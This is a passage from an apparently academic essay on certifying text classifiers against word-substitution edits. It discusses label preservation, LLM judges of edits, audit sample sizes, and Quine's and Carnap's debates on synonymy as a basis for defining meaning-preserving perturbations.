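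But R measures which class a word tends to appear in, and this can differ from how the word affects the verdict. If documentaries mostly had good reviews, as in the earlier example, the filter would favour the word "documentary" in positive reviews and might reject it in negative ones. A classifier trained on the same reviews could have the same bias, and then the filter would not expose the classifier's mistake.

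The filter also depends on a classifier for its training data. Reviews contain sentences that don't match their overall label, so Lei and colleagues kept only the sentences that a classifier assigned to the review's class with more than 99% confidence. Which sentences the filter treats as positive therefore depends partly on the kind of system it is supposed to help test.

PLAT generates 5,000 candidates for each phrase, removes those that fail the filter, and picks the survivor that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the original label. If a candidate that changes the true label gets past the filter, a good classifier's confidence in the original label will drop sharply, so PLAT is likely to pick that candidate. The filter's error rate can therefore be much higher among the chosen phrases than among all 5,000 candidates.

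To avoid the cost of testing the filter with people, Lei and colleagues trained new classifiers on edited reviews that kept their original labels, reasoning that wrong labels would lower accuracy. Accuracy on the Yelp test set was 88.8% with the filter and 87.3% without it, a small gain. PLAT's much larger advantage over CLARE in the human study reflects its whole design, not just the filter.

### Language models as judges

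Researchers now often use a general-purpose language model to check whether an edit keeps the label or the meaning. The evidence that this works is stronger for meaning than for labels, though the label studies used older models.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five language models edit news items, film reviews and entailment pairs to try to flip the correct label. Ninety people then labeled samples of the edited texts, and the researchers compared the share of successful flips according to these labels with the share reported by 15 judge models. Even with the best choice of judge, the two shares differed by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Each human figure is based on 45 texts, so chance could explain a gap of several points, but not one that large.

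People found that every edited entailment pair in the sample had a new label, but the model judges missed many of these changes. On film reviews, the models mostly reported too many label changes. The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the editor and had no special training on the dataset. BERT and RoBERTa models trained for the task were among the most accurate on ordinary text but often judged edited text poorly, perhaps because edited text falls halfway between two labels more often than ordinary text does. All the judges were open models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

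*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's judgments about meaning with those of two human annotators on 150 edited texts. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model agreed with each annotator (0.68 and 0.64) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63).

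High agreement can also come from a sample with few bad edits. For *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o judged 2,400 paraphrased texts and found only five that changed the meaning. Its ratings agreed well with those of three experts, but a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with GPT-4o on just those five texts. To learn whether a judge catches bad edits, researchers need to test it on many of them. *perturber* did this with edits designed to change the content, and its judge called the meaning unchanged in 15% of them, compared with 67% of the edits meant to preserve it.

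Cen and colleagues tested their system on more invalid rewrites, and it did badly until they had it check each part of a claim separately. When it judged each rewritten claim as a whole, it accepted 69.5% of the rewrites, while the experts accepted 45%. The reported error rates imply that it accepted about half of the invalid ones. The full version splits a claim into its subject, relation, object and qualifying details, such as dates and negations, then checks that the rewrite keeps each part. It accepted about 18% of the invalid rewrites and agreed with the experts on 87.5% of all pairs.

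*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for deciding when a model can replace human annotators. A model passes if it matches the rest of a group of annotators about as well as each member does. Passing on ordinary samples would justify using the model to estimate how often edits keep the label or meaning, but not using it as a filter inside an attack like PLAT, which tries thousands of edits and is likely to find the ones the model gets wrong.

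## Does holding the label fixed amount to demanding a perfect classifier?

If edits only have to keep the label, the largest possible S(x) is the set of all texts that share x's label. For a positive review, S(x) would contain every possible positive review. A model with a certificate for one positive and one negative review would then classify every review correctly.

The proof takes two lines. Suppose that f gives a single answer to all the texts with the same correct label, and that for each label y it is right about at least one text, a_y. Then for any text z whose correct label is y,

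f(z) = f(a_y) = O(a_y) = y = O(z).

The first equality holds because z and a_y have the same correct label, and the second because f classifies a_y correctly. Texts that the oracle rejects don't matter here, since they have no correct label.

Certified accuracy would also become useless. If the model misclassified a single positive review, no positive review could be certified, because the misclassified one would belong to all their perturbation sets. The same would hold for negative reviews, so on a test set split evenly between the two labels, the only possible scores would be 0%, 50% and 100%. A model that labeled everything positive would score 50%, while a model that misclassified only one positive and one negative review, out of all possible reviews, would score 0%.

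Nobody could write down S(x) either, because deciding whether a text belongs in it requires knowing the text's label, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

### A perfect distance is a perfect classifier

Defining S(x) by a distance doesn't avoid the problem if the distance must be aligned with the oracle, meaning that every text with x's label is closer to x than any text with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier by showing how to turn either one into the other.

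Suppose we have an aligned distance and store one positive review and one negative review. To classify a new review, we measure its distance to both and return the label of the nearer one. Alignment guarantees that the nearer one has the correct label, whichever two reviews we stored. This nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore always correct, although it uses only two labeled examples.

Suppose instead that we have a perfect classifier. We set the distance between two texts to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, and the texts at distance 0 from x are exactly the ones that share x's label, as in the collapse argument above.

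But alignment is a much stronger condition than a certificate needs. If x is a positive film review, alignment requires a positive review of a different film, written in different words, to be closer to x than any negative review. A certificate is safe as long as S(x) contains no text with a different label. If S(x) also leaves out most of the texts with the same label, the guarantee covers fewer texts but still holds.

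### Three definitions of failure

Learning theorists define a model's stability and its correctness separately. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) give three definitions of when an edited input x′ counts as a failure.

| Definition | x′ is a failure if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ O(x) |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ O(x′) |

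Under each definition, the model's risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one failure in its perturbation set. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the corrupted-instance version "constant-in-the-ball" risk and the error-region version "exact-in-the-ball" risk, where the ball is the set of inputs within a fixed distance of x.

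A certificate that f(x′) = y rules out corrupted-instance failures, and a certificate that f(x′) = f(x) rules out prediction changes. Users care about error-region failures, because those are the texts the model gets wrong.

The definitions differ whenever the label changes within the set. Let x be "This is a good film", and let S(x) contain only x and "This is a bad film". A binary classifier can label these two sentences in four ways.

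| Answer for "good" | Answer for "bad" | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | fails | fails | passes |
| positive | positive | passes | passes | fails |
| negative | negative | passes | fails | fails |
| negative | positive | fails | fails | fails |

The top model classifies both reviews correctly but passes only the error-region test. The model below it does not distinguish "good" from "bad" and fails only the error-region test. If we replaced "bad" with "fine", the corrupted-instance and error-region columns would agree for every model.

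Label preservation means that the correct label stays the same for every input close to x. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity." If the model also classifies the unedited inputs correctly, all three definitions coincide.

The prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" only when every feature on a list is present, with each feature present or absent at random. Suppose the true rule lists 4 features and a model has learned a rule that lists 100. The model nearly always outputs "no", and getting it to output "yes" takes about 50 feature changes on average, so it is very robust under the prediction-change definition. But a typical input lacks only about two of the four features in the true rule. Adding them changes the correct answer to "yes", while the model still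 outputs "no". Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average distance to a mistake under the error-region definition is at most five changes.

Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the task is to say whether certain positions in a row of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. Changing any one of those positions changes the correct answer, so the correct labelling itself has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%, even when only one change is allowed. They prefer the exact version for this reason.

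The exact version has its own drawback because it needs correct labels for the edited inputs. Liu (2026) defines all three versions in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* but mostly uses the other two, because the true class of a perturbed input is usually unavailable.

Training data may not determine those labels either. If the reviews on a website contain the word "excellent" exactly when they give five stars, the labels might depend on the word or on the stars, and a learner could not find out which from any number of these reviews. After an edit that changes only the word, the two rules give different labels, so a learner that picked the wrong rule will mislabel the edited review. Gourdeau and colleagues use an example of this form, with bits in place of words and stars, and extend the result to every non-trivial class of labelling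 rules when nothing is known about how the data are distributed. They suggest that correctness throughout a ball may be "asking for too much".

This is a better objection than the collapse argument because it applies even when we want correctness only near the data. But it assumes that the learner receives only random labeled examples. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) studies learners that can also query the labels of inputs near their training examples, or query whether the model's labels are correct throughout a neighbourhood. For text, people would have to answer those queries.

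### Label preservation as a test

We can avoid the collapse by using the label to test S(x) instead of to define it. Someone first writes a rule that a computer can apply without knowing any labels, such as a list of permitted substitutes for each word. People then check whether the resulting set contains any text whose label has changed. If it doesn't, a certificate that f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x) also proves that the model classifies all of those texts correctly. The certificate doesn't cover texts outside the set, so the model can still misclassify them.

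Diochnos and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define risk by the error region and treat the other definitions as possible ways to estimate it when the true labels are unavailable.

A set can pass this test without revealing the correct labels. Suppose a list of harmless swaps, such as "film" for "movie", sorts a million reviews into 100,000 groups, and the label never changes within a group. Each group could still be positive or negative, so there are 2^100,000 ways to label the reviews, and the model has to learn the right one. In the collapse argument there are only two groups, so the model only has to learn which one is positive.

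Passing the test also removes one source of conflict between accuracy and robustness in training. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that if the correct label is constant across each perturbation set, the classifier that does best on ordinary inputs also does best under the worst permitted edits. This holds only with unlimited data, so robust training can still reduce accuracy in practice.

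Jia and colleagues already have sets of the right kind, since they fix each word's substitutes in advance. But they use a language model to screen each substitute separately, with the rest of the review unedited. They then include every combination of the substitutes that pass, without checking the combinations themselves.

One review in their appendix shows why that matters. It begins "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie", which their genetic search changed to "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie". The search also changed "I thought it was incredible" to "I figured it was unthinkable". Each change removes a little of the praise. The edited review remains positive, mainly because the writer still calls the film one of their favourites, but a few more changes like these could leave a reader unsure.

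### What 300 readings can show

The obvious audit is to draw random members of S(x) and have people label them. If a share p of the set has flipped labels, the chance of drawing n texts without finding a flip is (1 − p)^n. For n = 300, this chance is 5% when p is 0.99%. An auditor who finds no flips in 300 texts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of the set has flipped labels.

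For a review with 10^31 variants, 1% of them is 10^29 texts. Reading 30,000 variants instead of 300 would lower the limit to 10^27. If only one text in the set were flipped, the auditor would have to read 95% of the set to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The audit also covers only one review. Repeating it for each of 1,000 test reviews would take 300,000 readings. Drawing one variant from each of 300 reviews would take only 300, but it bounds only the average flip rate, and a few reviews could have much higher rates. Each variant also needs several readers, because individual readers in the attack study described earlier disagreed with the dataset on about 11% of unedited reviews. With one reader per variant, about 34 of the 300 would seem to have flipped even if none had.

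*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes two kinds of query that a learner might make. In a membership query, the learner asks for the correct label of one input, which human experts can often provide. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a model agrees with the truth everywhere, and requests a counterexample if it doesn't. People can't realistically answer an equivalence query, but random examples can replace it if an approximate answer is enough. Auditing a classifier on a sample of texts also gives only an approximate answer, whereas a certificate is supposed to cover every text.

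The auditor could get a similar result without a certificate by running the model on the same 300 variants and comparing its answers with the human labels. If they all matched, the model's error rate on the set would be below about 1%, with the same confidence. The certificate adds a guarantee that any mistakes the model makes in the set are on texts whose label has flipped.

That is useful against some attackers. A spammer wants a message that gets past the filter and is still spam. If the filter has a certificate for the original message, no edit in S(x) will get past it, even if some texts in S(x) are harmless. The filter would also block those harmless texts, which is a problem for honest senders.

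### Which combinations of words can flip a label?

An audit can rule out flips altogether if we make an assumption about how words combine, for example that every flip depends on at most t words. This means that once those words take particular values, the label flips regardless of the rest of the text.

Suppose a review has 103 words, each with one permitted substitute. The review then has 2^103 variants, or about 10^31. A random variant has a 1 in 2^t chance of containing any particular choice of t words, so if any flips exist, they make up at least 1/2^t of the variants. With eight substitutes per word, each word has nine possible values and the minimum share is 1/9^t. The table shows how many clean readings would then rule out all flips with 95% confidence.

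| Words that a flip depends on (t) | Readings needed, one substitute per word | Readings needed, eight substitutes per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 26 |
| 2 | 11 | 242 |
| 3 | 23 | 2,183 |
| 6 | 191 | about 1.6 million |

So 300 readings are enough for flips that depend on up to six words if each word has one substitute, but only up to two words if each has eight.

*Low-Degree Testing Over Boolean Slices* (2026) restates a classical lemma that gives the same limit under a related assumption. Let s_i be 1 if word i has been replaced and 0 otherwise, and write the rule for flips as a polynomial in these variables. If the label flips only when words 4 and 9 are both replaced, the polynomial is s_4 × s_9, which has degree 2. By the lemma, a polynomial of degree d is either zero everywhere or non-zero on at least 1/2^d of the inputs. If the degree is at most 6, the flip rate is therefore either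 zero or at least 1/64 (about 1.6%), so if an audit establishes that the rate is below 1%, the label never flips.

Choosing the texts deliberately takes even fewer readings. According to *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019), if no failure of a program involves more than t settings, trying every combination of t settings is effectively as good as testing everything. For pairs of words, nine edited versions of the 103-word review are enough. We assign each word a different group of five versions and replace it only in those. There are 126 such groups, enough for all 103 words. Any two groups overlap, so both words of any pair are replaced in at least one version. The groups also differ, so each word is replaced without the other in some version, and both words are unchanged in the original review. However, each edited version would have about half its words replaced and might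 be hard to read.

The survey supports the assumption for software, reporting that one or two settings cause most failures and that the number is unlikely to exceed six. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the same assumption in tests of deep learning systems under combined perturbations. But these are failures of programs, whereas an audit of S(x) looks for changes in human judgement. The assumption seems reasonable for short reviews, where one or two words usually decide the verdict, but it is harder to justify for long ones. Suppose a review contains 20 words of praise, each with a lukewarm substitute, and readers stop calling it positive only when all 20 have changed. Only about one variant in a million would flip, so 300 readings would almost certainly miss them all, even though there would be about 10^25 flipped texts.

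We can handle this case by assuming instead that replacing a word with a harsher one never makes a review more favourable. Then we can choose the harshest substitute for every word at once, and if readers still call the result positive, every other variant is positive too. Gourdeau and colleagues mention a related shortcut for rules that assign the label "yes" only when every listed feature is present. We start with all the features present, then leave out one feature at a time and ask for the label each time. With 103 features, 103 answers are enough to determine the correct label of all 10^31 inputs.

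This assumption often fails in ordinary language. "Hardly a disaster" is kinder than "hardly a masterpiece", although "disaster" is the harsher word. An auditor could exclude words that follow a negation, but sarcasm and comparisons with other films cause the same problem and are harder to detect.

Readers can also search for flips by trying to reverse a review's sentiment using only the permitted substitutes. This should find rare flips much more efficiently than random sampling, as it did for the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand. But a failed search doesn't prove that there are no flips, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust.

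The only way to avoid all these assumptions is to certify a set small enough to read. If a guarantee allows at most two of the 103 words to change, with one substitute each, S(x) contains 5,357 texts, including the original, and a team of readers could label them all. Allowing a third change raises the total to 182,208. Allowing only two changes but eight substitutes per word raises it to 337,017.

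## Does judging sameness by the task remove the problem of synonymy or hide it?

Readers in an audit of S(x) label texts and are never asked whether two texts mean the same thing. In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers argued that nobody could explain synonymy without relying on another notion that was just as unclear. If they were right, a guarantee covering "edits that keep the meaning" has no definite content, while one covering edits that keep the label may avoid this problem. None of these philosophers wrote about robustness, so the comparisons with classifiers are ours.

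### Quine's circle

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, attacked the idea that some statements, called analytic, are true purely because of what their words mean. "No unmarried man is married" is true because of its logical form, and it stays true whatever "man" and "married" stand for. "No bachelor is married" lacks that form until we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", so to explain why it is analytic, we need to know what a synonym is.

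A dictionary doesn't explain what makes two expressions synonymous. A lexicographer defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because speakers already use the two expressions alike, so the entry records an existing synonymy. Quine found only one kind of definition that creates synonymy by itself, which is introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation.

Quine then considered substitution. Two expressions are interchangeable *salva veritate* (Leibniz's phrase for "with truth preserved") if swapping one for the other never changes whether a statement is true. Some exceptions are trivial. "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" is true, but it becomes false if we substitute "unmarried man", which has twelve, and a bachelor of arts may be married. He set these cases aside by treating quotations and fixed phrases as single words.

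How much the test can detect depends on what the language can express. Imagine a language in which we can only state which things a predicate applies to and combine such statements with words like "and", "not", "all" and "some". Suppose also that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, which is the set of things a predicate is true of. Swapping one for the other never changes whether a statement in this language is true, because its truth depends only on the extensions of its predicates. The test therefore can't detect that the two predicates differ in meaning.

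Adding the word "necessarily" would separate them. Suppose that "necessarily" makes a true statement only when it is attached to an analytic one. Then "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart have a heart" is true, and "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart have a kidney" is false. But we can understand "necessarily" in this sense only if we already understand analyticity, which Quine wanted to explain using synonymy. He compared the reasoning to "a closed curve in space".

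Goodman had reached a more radical conclusion two years earlier, in "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, he wanted to account for meaning using extensions alone. "Unicorn" and "centaur" have the same extension, since neither applies to anything, but "unicorn picture" and "centaur picture" apply to different pictures. Goodman therefore proposed that two terms mean the same only if they have the same extension and so do the corresponding longer phrases built from them.

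This condition is impossible to meet. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" counts as a description of a bachelor but not as a description of an unmarried man, so "bachelor description" and "unmarried-man description" have different extensions. We can construct a phrase like this for any two words, so no two words are strictly synonymous. Goodman accepted that result but kept likeness of meaning, which is a matter of degree and depends on how interesting the differences are.

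### Labels in place of truth values

Sameness of label resembles Quine's substitution test quite closely.

| | Interchangeability salva veritate | Sameness of label |
|---|---|---|
| What has to stay the same | The truth value | The label |
| What the test is relative to | A language | A task |
| What it gives when few distinctions are available | Sameness of extension | The same answer to one question |
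| What would make it track meaning | A word such as "necessarily" | A question about meaning, such as whether two sentences are paraphrases |
| The cost of adding this | We must already understand analyticity | Annotators must already be able to judge sameness of meaning |

Sentiment analysis is like a language so poor that it can express only one distinction. Quine considered such poverty a defect because he was trying to explain analyticity, which the user of a sentiment classifier doesn't need to do. He also conceded that, for most purposes, sameness of extension is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about".

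Another of Quine's complaints is harmless here for the same reason. Some philosophers had hoped to define "analytic" by listing the analytic statements of an artificial language. Quine replied that such a list explains "analytic for this language" but not "analytic" itself. Similarly, knowing which reviews share a sentiment doesn't tell us what sameness is for other tasks, but a guarantee for a sentiment classifier doesn't need a general notion of sameness.

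Goodman's result does little to weaken the label rule either. Its counterpart is the task, mentioned earlier, of deciding whether a text is identical to x, and a sentiment guarantee can ignore that task. A system that has to hold the labels of many tasks fixed at once can ignore fewer tasks. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who builds S(x) from synonyms. If strict synonyms don't exist, whoever writes the list has to choose how alike two words must be to be listed together, as the makers of the usual lists do when they set a limit on distance or similarity.

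### What annotators are doing when they label

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, replied to Quine by describing how a linguist might study the German of a speaker named Karl. The linguist can show Karl various things and ask whether the word *Hund* applies to them. Karl's answers sort the things into those he would call *Hund*, those he wouldn't, and those he can't decide about, which gives the word's extension for Karl among the things tested. Carnap also wanted to find the word's intension, the general condition a thing has to meet before Karl will apply the word, and he counted two expressions as synonymous when they have the same intension. Quine accepted the study of extensions as sound science, as Carnap pointed out, but doubted that there were any facts about intensions to discover.

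Annotators who label reviews are in Karl's position, with reviews as the things and "positive" as the word. Researchers who collect these labels are working out the extension of "positive" among reviews, so they rely only on the part of the theory that both sides accepted and never have to ask whether two reviews mean the same thing.

Quine later devised a behavioural stand-in for synonymy that is much stricter than the label rule. He imagined a linguist who hears an unfamiliar people say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and notes whether a speaker assents or dissents. For that speaker, the stimulus meaning of the sentence consists of all the sensory stimulations that would prompt assent and all those that would prompt dissent. Two sentences are stimulus-synonymous for the speaker if they have the same stimulus meaning. "Bachelor" and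 "Unmarried man" pass this test, because any face that prompts an English speaker to assent to one will prompt that speaker to assent to the other.

In sentiment labelling, the reviews correspond to the stimulations in Quine's experiment, and the annotator answers the same question about each one ("Did the writer like it?"). Two positive reviews are like two glimpses that both prompt assent to "Gavagai", such as one of a white rabbit running and one of a brown rabbit asleep. Nobody would call those glimpses synonymous. Sameness of label is therefore a much weaker relation than stimulus synonymy, and it doesn't need to succeed as a theory of meaning.

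Stimulus synonymy doesn't quite capture sameness of meaning, because people's responses also depend on what they know. Indian nickels and buffalo nickels are the same coins, with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. Suppose someone makes a coin with the usual head but a different back. A novice may conclude that Indian nickels come in two kinds and call this coin an Indian nickel but not a buffalo nickel. An expert will call it a fake and use neither name for it. The two terms are stimulus-synonymous for the expert but not for the novice, because the expert knows more about coins. Quine suspected that no experiment could separate what people know about words from what their whole community knows about the world.

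A sentiment guarantee doesn't have to separate a sentence's meaning from general knowledge. Anyone who knows that *Plan 9 from Outer Space* is reputed to be one of the worst films ever made will read "The best film since *Plan 9 from Outer Space*" as an insult. The label is the same whether that reputation is part of the sentence's meaning or part of general knowledge.

### Replacing meaning openly

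We could also use the label in place of meaning and say so. Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, which means taking a vague notion, keeping the uses that were already clear, and making the rest more precise. For example, everyone would agree that changing "film" to "movie" leaves "This is a good film" the same in the relevant sense, and that changing "good" to "bad" doesn't. The label rule matches both judgements, but it departs from ordinary usage by also treating praise of *Jaws* and praise of *Alien* as the same.

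In 1951 Quine thought that explication still relied partly on synonymy, because a sentence in which the old notion was already clear has to keep its meaning when the new notion replaces it. He later dropped this requirement, using the ordered pair in mathematics as his example. All mathematicians need from ordered pairs is that (a, b) and (c, d) are the same pair only if a = c and b = d. Defining (a, b) as the set {{a}, {a, b}} achieves this, and so do other, conflicting definitions. Quine argued that because each definition works, there is no point in asking which one captures what an ordered pair really is.

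The label is a good replacement for meaning in a certificate, which requires only that no edit in the set changes the correct label. The label rule stipulates this, while the meaning rule ensures it only for tasks whose labels depend on meaning alone. People make a mistake when they forget the stipulation and treat accurate labels as proof of unchanged meaning, as in *LBA*.

Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, doubted that any stipulation can work without relying on an existing practice. Quine had said that he understood synonymy when someone introduces a new symbol as an abbreviation. They compared him to a man who understands what it is for one thing to fit into another only when someone made it to fit. In their view, people can make two expressions synonymous by convention only because expressions can already be synonymous through ordinary use. The label rule does rest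 on an existing practice, that of calling reviews positive or negative. Researchers can check whether annotators share this practice, and they don't need a practice of calling reviews synonymous.

### Does labelling bring meaning back in?

Annotators label a review by understanding it, so the label rule may seem to depend on meaning. Grice and Strawson's essay can be used to sharpen this objection. They argue that if we can sensibly ask what a sentence means, we can also say roughly that two sentences are synonymous when every true answer to "What does it mean?" about one is a true answer about the other. Anyone who relies on annotators to understand what a review means would then have accepted sameness of meaning too.

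They would have accepted it but not used it. Carnap describes two ways of finding out whether a car can accelerate at a certain rate. We can drive it and measure, or study the engine and calculate. Someone who measures the acceleration depends on the engine but doesn't need a theory of engines. Similarly, researchers can record that readers call a review positive without a theory of how the readers understood it. They don't have to deny that the review has a meaning or that another review might share that meaning.

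This answers the objection as it applies to the definition of a label-preserving edit. But readers' labels are measurements, and unlike a calculation, they cover only the reviews those readers have read.

### From labelled texts to a rule about words

People might label a few hundred variants of a review, but S(x) can contain 10^31, so researchers need a way to generalize from the labeled variants to the rest. The labels of whole texts aren't enough, because two texts with the same label can get different labels once we add the same words to both. "I laughed from start to finish" and "I was gripped from start to finish" are both positive. If we put "The film is a solemn tragedy" in front of each, the first becomes a complaint, while the second is still praise.

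A stronger relation between words would be enough. Let C[w] be a text with the word w at a particular place, and call w and w′ interchangeable for task T if

O_T(C[w]) = O_T(C[w′]) for every surrounding text C,

where we count rejection by the oracle as one more verdict. This is Quine's substitution test with labels instead of truth values. The definition doesn't mention meaning, and it has no counterpart to "necessarily".

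If every substitution on a list satisfies this condition, every combination of them is safe. We can turn x into any of its variants by changing one word at a time. The text at each step is the surrounding text for the next change, so the label never changes. For a 103-word review with one substitute per word, 103 facts about word pairs would therefore determine the labels of all 2^103 variants.

But each of those facts covers a huge number of cases. When we swap one word, the other 102 can be combined in 2^102 ways, or about 5 × 10^30, and a single exception makes the claim false. In the earlier example, a review has 20 words of praise, each with a lukewarm substitute, and readers stop calling it positive only when all 20 have changed. Swapping any one of these words is harmless unless the other 19 have already been swapped, so a reader who tried each substitute alone in the original review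 would approve them all.

Other exceptions are more like Quine's "bachelor of arts". "Cool" and "great" seem interchangeable in "a cool film", but replacing "cool" with "great" in "The film met with a cool reception" changes a report of failure into one of success. Quine could deal with fixed phrases by treating each as one word. Anyone compiling a substitution list would have to find every phrase in which a word has an unusual meaning and do the same.

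When we trust a substitution in texts that nobody will read, we are probably relying on our sense of what the words mean. We expect "film" and "movie" to be interchangeable in unread reviews because we take them to be synonyms. So although the label rule's definition leaves out synonymy, we still use synonymy as a reason to believe that a particular S(x) satisfies the rule.

In this more modest role, a vague notion of synonymy can suggest which edits are safe, as long as we can check them another way, and readers' labels let us do that. Carnap took a similar view of dictionaries. Suppose one linguist writes that *Pferd* means "horse", and another that it means "horse or unicorn". We can't test which is right with real animals, since there are no unicorns, but a linguist can show Karl, a German speaker, a picture of a unicorn and ask whether he would call it a *Pferd*. Each dictionary entry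 is therefore a hypothesis that a speaker's answers can count against. Variants of a review are easier to test, because we can write one out and give it to a reader.

An automatically generated list is weaker evidence that words are synonyms. Quine remarked that the "semantical rules" of an artificial language seem to differ from other true statements only by appearing under the heading "Semantical Rules". The same criticism applies to calling a list of neighbouring word vectors a synonym list. A program grouped the words because their vectors were close together. The name is no evidence that the words are interchangeable, and the chains from "good" to "bad" show that some of them aren't.

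Using one word list for several tasks makes the dependence on synonymy clearer. Jia and colleagues reused their sentiment lists for entailment, but sentiment labels can't justify that, because two words might be interchangeable for one task and not for the other. The lists would be safe for both tasks if each word and its substitutes meant the same thing, but that justification relies on the general notion of synonymy that the label rule seemed to make unnecessary.

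### Carnap's robot

Carnap also imagined a robot, and his account of it comes close to describing a certificate. The robot receives a word with an object or a description of one, and answers "yes", "no" or neither. An investigator could test it with examples, as with Karl, but one who had the blueprint could instead calculate how the robot would respond to things nobody had shown it. Carnap considered calculation more powerful because it can give a general answer, and sometimes a complete one.

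Interval bound propagation is a calculation of this sort. It starts from the network's weights and yields a conclusion about every text in S(x), including texts nobody has read. But those weights describe only f, and there is no blueprint for O. Carnap noted that nobody knew enough about the human nervous system to calculate a speaker's responses, and that is still true. Researchers can therefore prove what the classifier will answer on 10^31 texts, but they can learn what readers would answer only by asking them or by generalising from the texts they have asked about. Carnap observed that such generalisation risks error for extensions too, as it does throughout empirical science, and that nobody rejects extensions for that reason.

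Readers may also have no settled verdict to report. Carnap thought that Karl would seldom hesitate over which living creatures to call *Mensch* (human being), but might have no answer for a creature halfway between a man and a hawk, because he has never needed one. Carnap called this intensional vagueness. Many of the texts in a large S(x) raise a similar problem. Few people write reviews in which half the words are second choices, and readers' habits may not determine whether such a review is positive.

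In those cases O(x′) has no settled value for more annotation to uncover. A certificate still requires the answer y, since it treats all members of S(x) alike. Carnap allowed for vagueness by describing one condition under which a speaker applies a word and another under which the speaker refuses to. A cautious builder of S(x) could similarly admit only texts that readers would definitely label y, leaving out both the flipped and the undecided ones. The set would be smaller, but the certificate would require only answers that readers would give.

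### Tasks that ask about meaning

For a task like sentiment, then, we no longer need to define sameness of meaning, but we do need to know how words behave in texts that nobody has read, some of which have no definite label. This is a large problem, but it differs from Quine's, because he would have had doubts about synonymy even if people had read and judged every sentence in the language.

Quine's problem does return when the task itself is about meaning. Deciding whether two questions are duplicates can be such a task. "How far away is the Evening Star?" and "How far away is the Morning Star?" always have the same answer, because both names refer to Venus. Astronomers had to discover this, so Quine, using an example of Frege's, treats the names as different in meaning. If questions count as duplicates whenever they have the same answer, these two are duplicates, and the label depends only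 on reference. If duplicates must have the same meaning, annotators have to use the notion that Quine found obscure, and recording their verdicts as labels doesn't make it clearer.

Entailment has a similar ambiguity. Anyone who knows some anatomy can safely infer "Rex has a kidney" from "Rex has a heart", but the words alone don't guarantee it. Annotators asked what a reader would reasonably infer can accept this inference. Those asked what follows from the sentence's meaning must recognise which statements of the form "if the first sentence is true, so is the second" are analytic.

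Grice and Strawson would not consider such instructions hopeless. They point out that people who use the terms "analytic" and "synthetic" (the word for statements that depend on facts) largely agree about which statements are which, including new examples as well as the ones they learned from. In their view, this is enough to show that the terms mark a real distinction, whether or not anyone can define it. Agreement about new examples is important because people who had merely memorised a list of approved synonyms would agree about everything on it, and we would learn nothing from that about words that weren't on the list.

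They also show how someone could teach such a distinction without defining it. Suppose a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic. We don't believe him, but we know that hearing the child explain the theory and answer questions about it would change our minds. Now suppose he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally. We don't know what evidence to look for, and end up suspecting that he doesn't understand his own words. A pupil who sees the difference between these reactions has begun to learn the difference between what is impossible in fact and what is impossible by meaning. Annotation guidelines often work in the same way, by giving a few contrasting examples for annotators to generalize from.

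Goodman denied that he had any such ability. In a 1947 letter to Quine and the philosopher Morton White, he said of "analytic" that he didn't "even know how to apply the terms". With other notions he couldn't define, such as confirmation, he could usually sort the examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as undermining Grice and Strawson's reply, which assumes that people grasp the distinction before anyone explains it. But one philosopher's report is weak evidence about how far other people agree, which we can test directly.

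Carnap cited an early study in which the philosopher Arne Naess gave people pairs of sentences and asked whether both expressed the same assertion to them. Carnap thought the results strongly supported his view that claims about meaning can be tested. Recent annotation studies offer mixed support. The two people who judged edits for *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* agreed well beyond chance. But many of Hauser and colleagues' workers at first accepted a swap of "good" for "bad", apparently because both words fit the context. Annotators may thus agree with one another while answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

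Another of Naess's questions might prevent some of these misunderstandings. He asked whether people could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one sentence and reject the other. For an edited review, researchers could ask annotators to describe a film that would make the original true and the edited version false. This is easy if the edit changed "good" to "bad", and an annotator who thought the question was about grammar would probably notice the mistake. This method would not satisfy Quine, because the annotator has to decide which circumstances are possible, but it would give researchers something more specific to check than a yes or no.

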